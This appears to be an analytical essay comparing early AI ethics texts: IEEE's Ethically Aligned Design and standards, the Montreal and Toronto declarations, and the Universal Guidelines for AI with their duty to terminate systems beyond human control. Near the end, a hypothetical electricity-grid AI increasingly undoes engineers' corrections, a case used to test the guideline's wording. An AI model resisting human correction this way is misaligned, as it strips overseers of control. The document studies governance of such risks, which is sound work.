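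Other explanations are speculation, although the First Edition makes some of them reasonable. It lists further review criteria, including the "maturity of the specific chapters", consistency with IEEE's policy statements, and the need for IEEE to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. Neutrality could have been a problem for the weapons chapter, and reviewers might have thought a chapter about systems that did not yet exist was immature. Version 2's executive summary had grouped the three missing subjects with affective computing under "Future Technology Concerns", and only affective computing made it into the First Edition. That fits a preference for present-day technology, but IEEE never connected these criteria with the omissions. Another possibility is that the AGI committee's volunteers moved on to other work.

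The omission matters less for the first governmental texts, because officials drafting in 2018 had version 2, which included the AGI chapter. Havens said the OECD used that version. If those officials left the subject out, IEEE's later removal of the chapter was not the reason. Anyone who came to *Ethically Aligned Design* after March 2019, however, would probably have opened the First Edition, which had no such chapter. The First Edition was also the version that the Standards Association's board endorsed and offered to governments "for consideration and guidance".

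### From principles to standards

The document's ideas also spread through the IEEE 7000 series of standards, which covers ethical questions such as privacy and bias rather than IEEE's usual subjects, such as safety and whether devices can communicate. The first three projects were under way by December 2016, and there were 14 by the First Edition. A "P" before the number marks an unfinished project.

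P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, shows how a principle could become a specification. The Initiative's committee on general principles had said that people should be able to trace the cause of any harm, and another committee had compared this to the flight data recorder in an aircraft. The general principles committee then inspired P7001, which IEEE's Vehicular Technology Society supported. IEEE said P7001 was meant to help users understand why a technology makes certain decisions, and gave the example of an event data recorder in a self-driving car.

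If such a car braked hard on an empty road and injured a passenger, a manufacturer bound only by a principle of transparency could publish a general description of its software and declare that it had complied. With a recorder, an investigator could see that a camera picked up a shadow, and that the software classified it as a pedestrian and ordered the brakes on. The passenger would need a much simpler explanation, perhaps a message that the car had mistaken a shadow for a person.

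The finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, accounts for such differences by setting out measurable levels of transparency for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. An assessor can then test how far a system meets each group's needs. A maker or buyer has to decide which levels a given product needs, because the standard does not require the same level for every system.

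Like other IEEE standards, IEEE 7001 is voluntary and becomes binding only if a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of influence on governments. A regulation that cites it by number, or a public tender that requires suppliers to reach a particular level, would be better evidence. IEEE also built contacts with officials through the Council on Extended Intelligence, which its Standards Association launched with the MIT Media Lab. The council's members included people from the European Parliament and Commission, the House of Lords and the OECD.

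The AGI chapter had no equivalent of P7001. In the First Edition, IEEE named the committees that inspired eight of the 14 projects, and the AGI committee was not among them. The closest project in subject was P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which overlaps with the chapter's advice that systems should fail gracefully. But IEEE listed only its Reliability Society as a supporter of P7009, and fail-safe engineering is much older than concern about AGI.

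IEEE did much more follow-up work on extended reality after publishing that chapter. It set up a group to continue the chapter's work, and the group has produced eight white papers. A later standards project, P7030, uses *Ethically Aligned Design* as IEEE's stated approach to assessing the ethics of extended reality systems.

The Initiative returned to the subject of safety after its executive committee met in 2023. IEEE announced a renewed programme that would build a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design" into AI, including generative AI. "Safety by Design" resembles the AGI committee's 2016 phrase "safe by design", but such wording is too common in engineering to show that the new programme drew on the old chapter.

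## The Montreal Declaration: an expert draft revised by public deliberation

Whereas IEEE invited written comments on its drafts, the Université de Montréal took its draft to public libraries, where residents discussed it in small groups with a facilitator. In this method, which the organisers called co-construction, a committee of experts writes a first version, members of the public deliberate on it, and the experts revise it. The draft of November 2017 had seven values, and the final Declaration of December 2018 had ten principles.

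Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a political philosopher, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, directed the process. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) names nine authors of the draft, most of them professors of philosophy, law or computer science. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and then scientific director of the Montreal AI institute Mila, and Joëlle Pineau, who taught at McGill University and ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. The committee presented its draft at the end of a forum on 2 and 3 November 2017, which the Université de Montréal organised with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder.

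The seven values were well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. A principle adds an instruction to a value, such as to increase well-being or to respect autonomy. The committee kept the principles simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete them.

### How the workshops worked

In the first round, more than 500 people took part in 15 deliberations over three months, in groups of five to eight, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Dilhac later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there had been over 20 events in eight months (openparliament.ca). That longer period includes the autumn sessions listed in Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, such as a discussion with arts organisations, a workshop in Paris and a day with about 50 union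 officials and employees.

Participants discussed short fictional scenarios set in Quebec in 2025. Nine researchers and students wrote 18 of them, covering education, health, the smart city, justice and work. A typical library session lasted three hours and began with an introduction to AI and its ethics. Participants then wrote down the problems they saw in a scenario, discussed them, and in some groups used stickers to vote for the most important. They went on to propose measures that Quebec could adopt between 2018 and 2020, and each group wrote an imaginary newspaper front page from 2020 announcing one of its measures.

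One education scenario, which Dilhac and Abrassart print in full, is set on 28 August 2025. The previous year, a teacher called Carmen was slow to notice that her pupil Samuel had learning difficulties. She attributed his low marks to a possible attention disorder, and the conversation with his parents went badly. Now she hands out electronic bracelets to her new class. An AI system called AlterEgo uses the bracelets and the pupils' tablets to detect stress, lapses of attention and changes in reading speed. It recommends exercises for each child and suggests parts of the lesson that Carmen could cut. One father asks whether AlterEgo will mark the exams too.

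The group that discussed the story asked how long the pupils' data had been collected and who had access to it. They worried that a child might have to live with "his profile" for an entire school career, and that this could lead to discrimination. They selected a proposal to train staff, pupils and parents in digital literacy.

That training would help parents understand what a profile can do to a child, but it would not oblige the school to delete one. The final *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Université de Montréal, 2018) comes closer to addressing the group's worry. It forbids using data to "lock individuals into a user profile" and gives education as one of the fields where this matters most. The discussion may well have contributed to that clause, but the organisers were already thinking about the problem, since they had written a second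 AlterEgo scenario in which the system steers pupils towards careers based on their school records.

### Who took part

The organisers recruited experts through university faculties and research centres. They advertised to the general public on their partners' websites and social media, but the libraries' local efforts were the most effective. Participants therefore chose to come, whereas organisers of a citizens' assembly usually select its members by lot to resemble the population.

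Men and women attended in nearly equal numbers, according to a breakdown that covers only 227 of the 500 or more participants. A large majority of participants had post-secondary education, and people aged 19 to 34 were heavily represented.

The skew is a problem by the organisers' own standards. Dilhac and Abrassart set four conditions for good deliberation: a group as diverse as possible, relevant information, moderation, and repetition with many small groups. They based part of their case on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 40%.

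Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledged that discussion breaks the condition of independence. They argued that well-organised discussion makes each person more likely to be right, and that repeating it with new groups recovers some of the benefit of numbers. However, the groups were not fully independent of each other either, because they heard similar introductions and worked from the same set of scenarios. The library participants also received a booklet with examples of possible recommendations. Every group in the first round agreed on the need for legal provisions, training for all and independent bodies to oversee AI. This agreement is less impressive if the booklet had already suggested such measures. Dilhac and Abrassart thought that the two groups they followed in detail had gone well beyond the booklet's very general examples, and some proposals support this view. One group, for example,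 wanted an insurance fund, paid for by productivity gains from AI, to help workers retrain.

The theorem also requires a question with a right answer, such as whether a bracelet measures attention accurately. It is much less clear that there is a right answer in the case of Soline, an 80-year-old in one of the health scenarios, whose care robot lets her family check every conversation she has with it.

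### From seven values to ten principles

Six months before the final text, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018) listed themes from the workshops that could become new principles. Readers can therefore compare the draft, the reported results of the deliberations and the final Declaration.

| Final principle | In the 2017 draft | Possible new principle in June 2018 | Example of a requirement |
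|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Yes | – | AI should not add to stress or a sense of digital harassment |
| Respect for autonomy | Yes | – | Public institutions must not use AI to promote one idea of the good life |
| Privacy and intimacy | As privacy | – | People have a right to disconnect in private life |
| Solidarity | No | No | AI should not replace people where human relationships matter |
| Democratic participation | As democracy | Transparency, later part of this principle | Authorities must have access to the code of algorithms |
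| Equity | Within justice | Yes | AI must help to reduce social inequalities |
| Diversity and inclusion | Within justice | Yes | AI must not make behaviour and opinions uniform |
| Prudence | No | Yes | Developers must test systems before putting them on the market |
| Responsibility | Yes | – | Only human beings may decide to kill |
| Sustainable development | No | Yes | Data centres must aim for the greatest energy efficiency |

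Four of the five possible principles from June became principles in December. There is good evidence that the deliberations changed the Declaration, though all of it comes from the organisers. The timing is consistent with that influence, the themes were absent from the draft's list of values, and the organisers attributed them to the workshops. The evidence is weaker for the environment, because the organisers had introduced the subject themselves in a scenario that gave a family a social score based on its carbon footprint.

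Solidarity was not on the June list, so the committee probably chose that heading, but there is more evidence that the principle's content came from participants. They had asked for good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve. At the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montreal, pupils and retired people discussing a smart refrigerator talked about cooking as an act of affection, which no other session on the same scenario had raised.

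Knowledge, by contrast, disappeared as a separate principle, even though participants had ranked it alongside well-being and justice among their priorities. Some of it survives in clauses on digital literacy, intelligible systems and open research. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledged that the committee did not simply record what people said in the workshops, and that its choice of principles also depended on coherence and on balancing different values. They describe no vote by participants on the final ten principles. All nine people who wrote the draft were among the 18 credited with writing the final text.

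The organisers' account of public opinion also changed. In June they reported that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, whatever the application. In the final report, Dilhac and Abrassart limited this to cases where fundamental interests are at stake. The corresponding clause in the Declaration applies to decisions about a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and only "where time and circumstance permit". The June summary also reported a call for more coercive measures to limit companies' influence, while the final summary kept the aim of limiting that influence without mentioning coercion. The autumn sessions may have produced more moderate opinions, or the organisers may have edited the summary to fit the principles they were writing.

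The final text has 62 numbered clauses, and the team added 35 policy recommendations. Some clauses are much more exact than anything in the Asilomar list, which makes at least one mistake easy to see. Under the responsibility principle, it is not reasonable to blame developers for harm if their system was "reliable" and people used it as intended. The glossary defines a reliable system as one with a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Read literally, the text would clear the developers of a diagnostic tool that is wrong 49 times in 100. The prudence principle does require "strict reliability" but gives no figure.

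### Objections to the process

Participants and observers asked whether the exercise was academic vanity, and whether there were already too many manifestos. Some thought that writing ethical principles for AI amounted to endorsing both AI and a view of society that reduces social problems to technical ones. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such a profitable technology.

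Dilhac and Abrassart replied that these objections had a basis in history and deserved a serious answer. But they argued that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its course, so critics should join the deliberation and help steer it. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants stricter rules, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks schools should not use a system like AlterEgo at all, because that scenario begins on the day Carmen hands out the bracelets. Participants could still have rejected the system, but their task was to work out how to introduce AI responsibly.

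Little evaluation of the method has been published. The university named Lise Gauvin, dean of its school of public health, to lead an evaluation of the process and its impact, but the university's account of the project includes no results. *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) instead examines how to put the Declaration's idea of responsibility into practice.

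Bengio (2018) was more confident, writing in *The Montréal Declaration* that the text rested on "vast consensus". The process reached people whom expert committees would not normally have consulted. But the stickers recorded priorities within one group, so nobody knows what share of the participants, let alone of Quebec's population, agreed with the ten principles.

### The caution principle and extreme risks

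The eighth principle is called "Caution" in the English table of contents and "Prudence" on its own page. It requires everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harmful consequences "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures to avoid them. Its clauses cover research with both beneficial and harmful uses, the publication of dangerous algorithms, testing before release, the protection of personal data, and the public sharing of errors.

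The clause on publication is the most relevant to extreme risks. It calls restricting access to an algorithm prudent when misuse both endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Suppose publishing one algorithm has a 90% chance of leading to ten deaths, and publishing another has a 1% chance of leading to a million. The expected number of deaths is nine in the first case and 10,000 in the second, but the clause clearly covers only the first. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risks ties precautions to expected impact, so it supports stronger precautions in the second case.

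A developer could still restrict the second algorithm on the basis of the general duty to anticipate harm. But the Declaration does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, AGI or superintelligence. It requires that people always be able to verify that a system is doing what they programmed it to do, which would help them notice a loss of control, but not that they be able to shut the system down.

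The drafters knew about these subjects. Bengio had attended the Asilomar conference, and Dilhac and Abrassart credited its principles as a precedent. But they wanted to discuss everyday technology, and regretted that most people still associated AI with conscious machines plotting to get rid of humanity. Their 18 scenarios looked only seven years ahead, and none involved catastrophic harm. The absence of extreme risks from the Declaration is therefore poor evidence that the public had considered them and thought them unimportant. Bengio was worried at the time that autonomous weapons could "destabilize the world order", but the Declaration deals with them only by reserving the decision to kill for human beings.

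### Uptake in Canada and Quebec

The organisers wanted more than voluntary compliance. Bengio hoped the principles would become the basis for new laws, and he sensed strong willingness in both the provincial and federal governments. Dilhac, testifying before the House of Commons ethics committee, presented the Declaration as a guide for standards, legislation and regulation. He also told members that industry should stop wanting to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, although the head of Facebook's Montreal laboratory had helped to write the Declaration's principles. His testimony shows that members of Parliament knew of the Declaration, but as evidence of influence it is only about as strong as a citation and much weaker than adoption by name.

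Bengio and Dilhac, who both worked on the Declaration, also sat on the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. Bengio became its co-chair in 2019, though shared membership alone is weak evidence of influence.

The most important federal rules on public-sector AI are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before they use it, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. The requirement for a human decision resembles a clause in the Declaration, but officials circulated drafts of the directive in 2018, before the Declaration was final, and Canadian administrative law already required fair procedures. The directive's main tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has the same name as a framework that the AI Now Institute in New York published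 in April 2018, so the institute is a likelier source for the tool than the Declaration.

The consultation on Canada's next AI strategy has no firmer link to the Declaration. More than 11,300 people took part online in October 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026). But governments consulted the public long before 2018, and collecting comments online is different from co-construction, in which participants have to argue with one another and agree on proposals.

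The Fonds de recherche du Québec, a public body, helped to launch the project, so its later praise for the Declaration is weak evidence that the text changed anyone's mind. The privacy legislation that Quebec amended in 2021 offers a stronger clue. Since September 2023, public bodies have had to tell people when they make a decision about them exclusively by automated processing of personal information. On request, they must also give the reasons and the "principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The Declaration had defined justifying a decision as making transparent "the most important factors and parameters" behind it.

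The Declaration and the Quebec law both pair "factors" with "parameters", which is a more distinctive similarity than a shared reference to transparency, and the Declaration came first, in the same province. But French rules from 2017 already required public bodies to disclose an algorithm's parameters on request, and Quebec's legislators could easily have known them. It is plausible that the Declaration influenced the law, but proving it would take a drafting note or a submission that connects the two texts. The law is narrower than the Declaration because it does not apply when an official makes the decision with an algorithm's help.

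### The team's part in UNESCO's consultation

The team's method had more visible influence elsewhere than its principles did. In 2020 UNESCO consulted the public on the first draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. For the consultation, Mila and Algora Lab, Dilhac's research group at the university, ran online deliberation workshops with participants from several parts of the world. UNESCO's experts then revised the draft.

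The Montreal team therefore had direct access to the drafting process while the text could still change. This is better evidence of influence than shared authorship alone, but the workshops were meant to collect other people's opinions. If UNESCO accepted a clause proposed by a participant in another country, the credit would belong to that participant and to co-construction, and the ten Montreal principles might have played no part. Even the Recommendation's attention to the environment, which the Declaration shares, could easily have come from UNESCO's own long-standing work on sustainable development.

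## The Toronto Declaration: existing human rights law applied to machine learning

The Toronto Declaration applies existing human rights treaties to machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data. The Montreal team asked the public which values AI should serve, whereas the Toronto Declaration starts from the view that governments had already answered much of that question in those treaties.

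Amnesty International and Access Now, a group that campaigns for human rights online, led the drafting. A committee of activists and academics contributed, according to Access Now (2018), and more than 30 experts worked on the text at a full-day event on 15 May 2018. The two organisations launched the declaration the next day at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights in Toronto.

Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, endorsed the text at its launch. Amnesty International reported that the drafters hoped companies and states would eventually adopt it too. The Toronto Declaration website now lists 24 civil society organisations, including the two that led the drafting, but none of them is a government.

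### What states and companies owe

The Declaration's full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, has 59 numbered paragraphs. Much of it depends on a 1989 definition by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee defined discrimination as any distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights.

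The word "effect" is especially important for machine learning because a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. If a company that has mostly hired men trains a hiring system on its past decisions, the system may learn to mark down any CV that mentions a women's football team.

States have binding duties not to use discriminatory tools themselves and to protect people from discrimination by companies, including through legislation. A public body must investigate a machine learning system for discrimination before using it and throughout its use, and where possible before buying it. It should tell the public where it uses such systems and explain clearly how they reach decisions. In high-risk contexts, it should not use systems that are too opaque to allow accountability. A government keeps all these responsibilities when it hires a contractor.

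The Toronto Declaration says companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights, using the term from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It says they should look for potentially discriminatory outcomes, act to prevent them, track the results, and be open about what they found and did. If the risk is too high or impossible to mitigate, they should not deploy the system in that context.

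People whose rights a system has violated are entitled to a remedy, which can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the violation will not happen again.

The Toronto Declaration's wording is sometimes weaker than its argument. It lists impact assessments among the things that a state's investigation "may include". Its conclusion calls on governments and companies to avoid discrimination "where possible", a qualification missing from the 1989 definition.

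### A wrong debt letter under each approach

In a June 2020 report, Tendayi Achiume, then the United Nations special rapporteur on racism, described robo-debt, an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. For six months in 2016 and 2017, the system sent about 20,000 debt letters a week. An investigation estimated that between 20% and 40% were wrong, which would be at least 100,000 letters. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money.

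Many of the errors came from averaging annual income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her $26,000 for the year, spread evenly over 26 fortnights, comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while on benefits and receives a debt letter. Achiume called the system machine learning, but this calculation is much simpler. The Declaration extends many of its norms to "related data systems", so those norms would still apply.

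If the woman had only a list of ethical values, she could cite the Asilomar principle that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. The Montreal Declaration would help her more, since it requires decisions like this one to be justifiable to the people they affect. But neither text gives her a claim against anyone, and a minister could reply that the government had never signed either of them.

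Under the human rights approach, she holds a right and the Australian state owes her a duty, because Australia has ratified the treaties. The government should have checked the calculation before sending any letters and explained to her how it reached the figure. It should now cancel the debt and compensate her for any harm. If a contractor built the system, the contractor was also responsible for looking for discriminatory outcomes. Achiume argued that the errors harmed Indigenous Australians most, because they receive benefits at higher rates and face more barriers to challenging a letter. That effect could amount to racial discrimination even if no official intended it.

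Courts did help, though not by applying equality law. In November 2019, in a case that concerned social security law, the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. Human rights law was more directly useful in the Netherlands, where in February 2020 a court in The Hague relied on the right to private life to stop a system that combined government databases to flag possible benefit fraud.

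### The case for existing law, and the objections

Achiume argued that companies' ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how they develop software unless someone can hold the companies to account. She expected companies to put their duties to shareholders first when profits conflict with the rights of a marginalised group. Human rights law, by contrast, already identifies who has a duty to uphold rights, courts and UN committees have spent decades interpreting it, and governments can apply it without first agreeing on a new set of values.

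The drafters called this law "universal, binding and actionable", which is only partly true. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In Australia and the United States, people generally cannot sue under a human rights treaty until the legislature has written it into domestic law. Achiume pointed out that the prohibition of racial discrimination is a peremptory norm, which no state may depart from, but the prohibition does not have that status for every ground on the Declaration's list.

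It may be unclear how even settled law applies to software. For example, a court might use a program to predict who will reoffend. In one group, 50 people out of 100 will reoffend, and in another, 20 out of 100 will. The program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and about four-fifths of those flagged in each group do reoffend. By that measure, it treats the groups equally. But among the people who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 (20%) in the first group and 4 out of 80 (5%) in the second.

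The Declaration does not specify which of these measures must be equal. A judge would probably ask whether the unequal effect served a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it. That leaves a lot of uncertainty, but at least a judge would decide after hearing both sides, whereas a developer following a list of values could choose whichever measure made the program look fair.

Some harms have no identifiable victim. If an employer's software reduces women's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, and 1,000 women apply, about 20 lose an interview. None of the 1,000 can show that she was one of them, and most will not know that software was involved. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

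Better legal procedures can solve part of this problem. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026) encourages governments to consider letting victims sue as a group. It also favours letting equality bodies sue in their own name, without waiting for an individual to complain. If a company has allegedly done nothing to prevent bias, the rules could require it to prove that it did not discriminate. These measures would help the 1,000 applicants because they belong to a group that a court can compare with another. The measures would do much less about a harm that affects everyone, such as a general loss of trust in the news.

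The duties on companies are also weak. Achiume acknowledged that international human rights law directly binds only states, and that technology companies face few if any legal requirements to prove that their systems comply with it. The Toronto Declaration says that states must pass laws to bind companies. This is legally correct, but people whose governments have not done so are not much better protected than they would be by a list of ethical values. Achiume also warned that companies could invoke human rights for public relations, which is the usual complaint about AI ethics, and she wanted due diligence to be mandatory.

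The Declaration says little about future systems. It mentions neither AGI nor catastrophic risk, although its drafters knew of the Asilomar Principles, which cover superintelligence and catastrophe, and cited them in a footnote. It does not cover weapons either, even though Human Rights Watch (2018) listed "undermining the laws of war" among the dangers of AI when explaining why it had joined. An accident that killed people of every race and sex in equal proportion would not count as discrimination, which is the Declaration's main concern.

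A defender of the Declaration could reply that its duties apply however capable a system is. Its advice not to deploy a system whose risks are too high also covers "other rights violations", which would include violations of the right to life. But that advice is about deployment, so a laboratory could follow it and still cause a disaster while training or testing a system.

### Citations and copied wording at the United Nations

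The Declaration's influence is easiest to show in two UN texts from 2020. Access Now cited the Declaration in a submission to Achiume, whose report then presented it as a model of how ethical guidelines should relate to binding law. The report also repeated the Declaration's three steps for companies and named their source, though those steps were largely condensed from the UN's own Guiding Principles.

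The other text is General Recommendation No. 36, on racial profiling by law enforcement officials. It comes from the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the experts who monitor the UN treaty against racism. No international human rights body had previously examined algorithmic profiling thoroughly, according to a legal commentary, *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*.

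The committee cited the Declaration in two footnotes, on due diligence and on independent audits, and also copied some of its wording. The Declaration says that companies should not deploy a system if they find that the danger to people's rights is "too high or impossible to mitigate". The committee's sentence opens with the same 20 words, except that it adds "human" before "rights". The committee made the advice stricter by adding that companies should not sell such a system either and should consider what a state is likely to do with it. Both texts also recommend "diversity, equity and other means of inclusion" in development teams, another phrase that two groups are unlikely to have written independently.

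Amnesty International, which helped draft the Declaration, had also commented on the committee's draft. Together with the citations and copied wording, this contact leaves very little doubt that the Declaration influenced the committee's text. But independent experts wrote both UN texts, and neither is legally binding. The texts show that the Declaration influenced people who advise and monitor governments, which is easier than influencing the governments themselves.

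The evidence is much weaker for the UN General Assembly, where governments vote. Its March 2024 resolution on AI called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This resembles the Declaration's advice to companies, but the UN human rights office had called for a ban on such systems in 2021, and its wording was closer to the resolution's. The Universal Guidelines for AI, published five months after the Declaration, also claim to be based on human rights, so a general reference to those rights cannot be traced to one source.

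### The Council of Europe and its treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. There is clear evidence that it influenced the Toronto Declaration, so here influence passed from governments to a non-governmental document. The declaration's explanation of due diligence cites a recommendation on internet companies that the Council had adopted earlier in 2018.

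Like the Declaration, the Council's 2026 recommendation on equality and AI calls for assessments before and during a system's use, explanations for the people affected, and effective remedies. But it does not cite the Declaration. It relies on the European Convention on Human Rights and the case law of the court in Strasbourg, and officials could have reached the same measures from those sources alone. The recommendation's proposals on group actions and the burden of proof have no counterpart in the Declaration.

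The same explanation fits the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires its parties to protect equality, provide remedies and manage risks to human rights. The preamble refers to existing human rights treaties and does not mention the Declaration.

The convention also leaves companies with weaker duties than public bodies. Its rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies through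 its AI Act.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but it was not yet in force. The European law journal eucrim explains that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. Only the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

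## The Universal Guidelines for AI and the duty to shut down uncontrollable systems

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, like the Toronto Declaration, rest on existing law, but they draw more on data protection law than on human rights treaties. The last of the twelve guidelines requires an institution to shut down an AI system once people can no longer control it, a duty absent from the Asilomar Principles and the Montreal and Toronto declarations.

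The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, founded the Public Voice coalition in 1996 to give the public a part in decisions about the future of the internet. The coalition brings campaigners to meetings with officials from the OECD, UNESCO and data protection authorities, and has paid for some campaigners to travel there. By 2018 it had dealt for two decades with the kinds of bodies it wanted to adopt its guidelines.

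The coalition released the guidelines at the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Three days later, EPIC reported more than 250 endorsements from organisations and experts in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), including one from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Raja Chatila, who chaired IEEE's ethics initiative, also signed. The total is approximate because nobody seems to have checked every entry. The list of organisations that CAIDP reproduces includes Privacy International and several national consumer associations, but also an entry from Fiji named "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk".

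### Rights, obligations and prohibitions

The guidelines consist of two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. The Public Voice's explanatory memorandum traces this structure to fair information practices, the rules on handling personal data that underlie most privacy law. Those rules give rights to individuals and duties to whoever holds their data. The guidelines use the word "institution" rather than "organization" to emphasise that the duties are permanent.

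If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, the applicant has a right to know the factors and logic behind the decision and to have a person make the final decision. The bank must state publicly that it is responsible for the system, and should have evaluated the system's purpose, benefits and risks before using it. It must also ensure that the decision is accurate and free of unfair bias, and know where the data came from.

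The memorandum makes both rights weaker than they first appear. It acknowledges that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, although an explanation must still be possible. It also acknowledges that nobody can approve each decision of a self-driving car in advance. In such cases, the right to human determination requires only that a person assess the outcome after the system fails.

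Three of the obligations go well beyond the usual subjects of privacy law. Institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, secure their systems against attack, and terminate systems that people can no longer control. But the stated concern of the Universal Guidelines is with systems that affect people's rights, and the text does not mention AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk.

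### What changed in the last two weeks

The Public Voice circulated a draft dated 9 October 2018 and invited comments by email. The final text differs from that draft in several substantive ways.

| Subject | Draft, 9 October | Final text, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Systems must not reflect bias | Systems must not reflect "unfair bias" |
| Reuse of data | Only within the original purpose of collection | No rule |
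| Evaluation before deployment | No rule | Required |
| Secret profiling | No secret profile on an individual | No secret profiling system |
| Government scores | No score on citizens or residents | No "general-purpose score" on them |
| Termination | If the institution "will lose control" | If human control is "no longer possible" |

The deleted rule on reusing data, a central principle of European data protection law, would have been very demanding for AI. A hospital that had collected scans to treat patients could not have used them to train a tumour detector unless training counted as part of the original purpose. The memorandum does not explain the deletion.

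The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) announced that the guidelines were open for signature but printed the draft versions of all twelve. Some people may therefore have endorsed the guidelines based on the earlier wording.

### When the duty to terminate begins

The twelfth guideline creates an "affirmative obligation", which in law is a duty to act. The draft required an institution to terminate a system if the institution "will lose control" of it. Because this duty depended on a prediction, it applied while the institution could still act, whereas the final text lets the institution wait until it has lost control.

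The drafters may have found a duty based on prediction unworkable, since the draft did not specify how likely or how near the loss of control had to be. But the final wording has a more serious problem. Read literally, it requires shutdown only once human control is impossible, but shutting a system down is itself a form of control, so nobody could carry out the duty when it applied.

A more sensible reading separates steering a system from stopping it. The duty would have a purpose if staff could not correct what a system does but could still cut off its electricity. The memorandum supports an even earlier trigger. It presumes that "systems must remain within human control" and calls for termination if "that is no longer possible". If "that" means *remaining* under control, an institution should act as soon as it can't keep the system under control in future, even if the off switch still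 works. This is close to the draft, but a company that wanted to keep its system running could point out that the guideline itself does not contain the word "remain".

The final text also changed whose control matters, from the institution's own to "human control" in general. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download knows that it will lose control of the copies, so the draft could have required it to terminate the model instead of releasing it. Under the final text, the duty does not apply, because each person who downloads the model controls a copy. The duty also does not clearly apply if criminals steal a system and run it themselves, because the system is still under human control.

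The new requirement to evaluate systems before deployment keeps some of the draft's foresight. The memorandum says a project "should not move forward" if the assessment reveals substantial risks, so an institution that expects to lose control of a system should not deploy it. The memorandum also calls for assessment to continue during deployment, but it does not specify what an institution should do if a system that passed its first assessment later becomes harder to control.

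### The clause applied to an electricity grid

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to balance supply and demand across a region. Engineers can overrule its instructions, but the system sometimes undoes their corrections. It undoes 1 in 100 in January, 10 in 100 by March, and 40 in 100 by May. In March, one of the engineers predicts that corrections will have no effect by August.

Under the draft, the company would have to shut the system down in March if it believed the engineer. Under the final text, it could keep running the system in May, because 60 of every 100 corrections still work and control is clearly possible. Even in August, its lawyers could argue that people were in control as long as somebody could unplug the servers.

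The guideline leaves the shutdown decision to the company rather than to a regulator or an outside expert, although European data protection authorities can already order an organisation to stop processing personal data. The company would lose money by shutting the system down, and would be admitting that it had let a dangerous situation develop. It also holds the records of the failed corrections, so outsiders might not know that a decision was needed.

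The company also has no agreed evidence to use. The guideline contains no measure of control, and the percentage of successful corrections is only one possible measure. A system that undid just one correction in 100 could be more dangerous than one that undid several, if the correction it undid was the order to disconnect a failing power line. EPIC acknowledged this problem three days after the release, when it told the US National Science Foundation that researchers still needed to develop tools for assessing "loss of autonomy", presumably meaning human autonomy. It also wrote that the duty covers systems that only support human decisions. Control is even harder to measure in those systems, because an official who always accepts the software's advice could in theory reject it.

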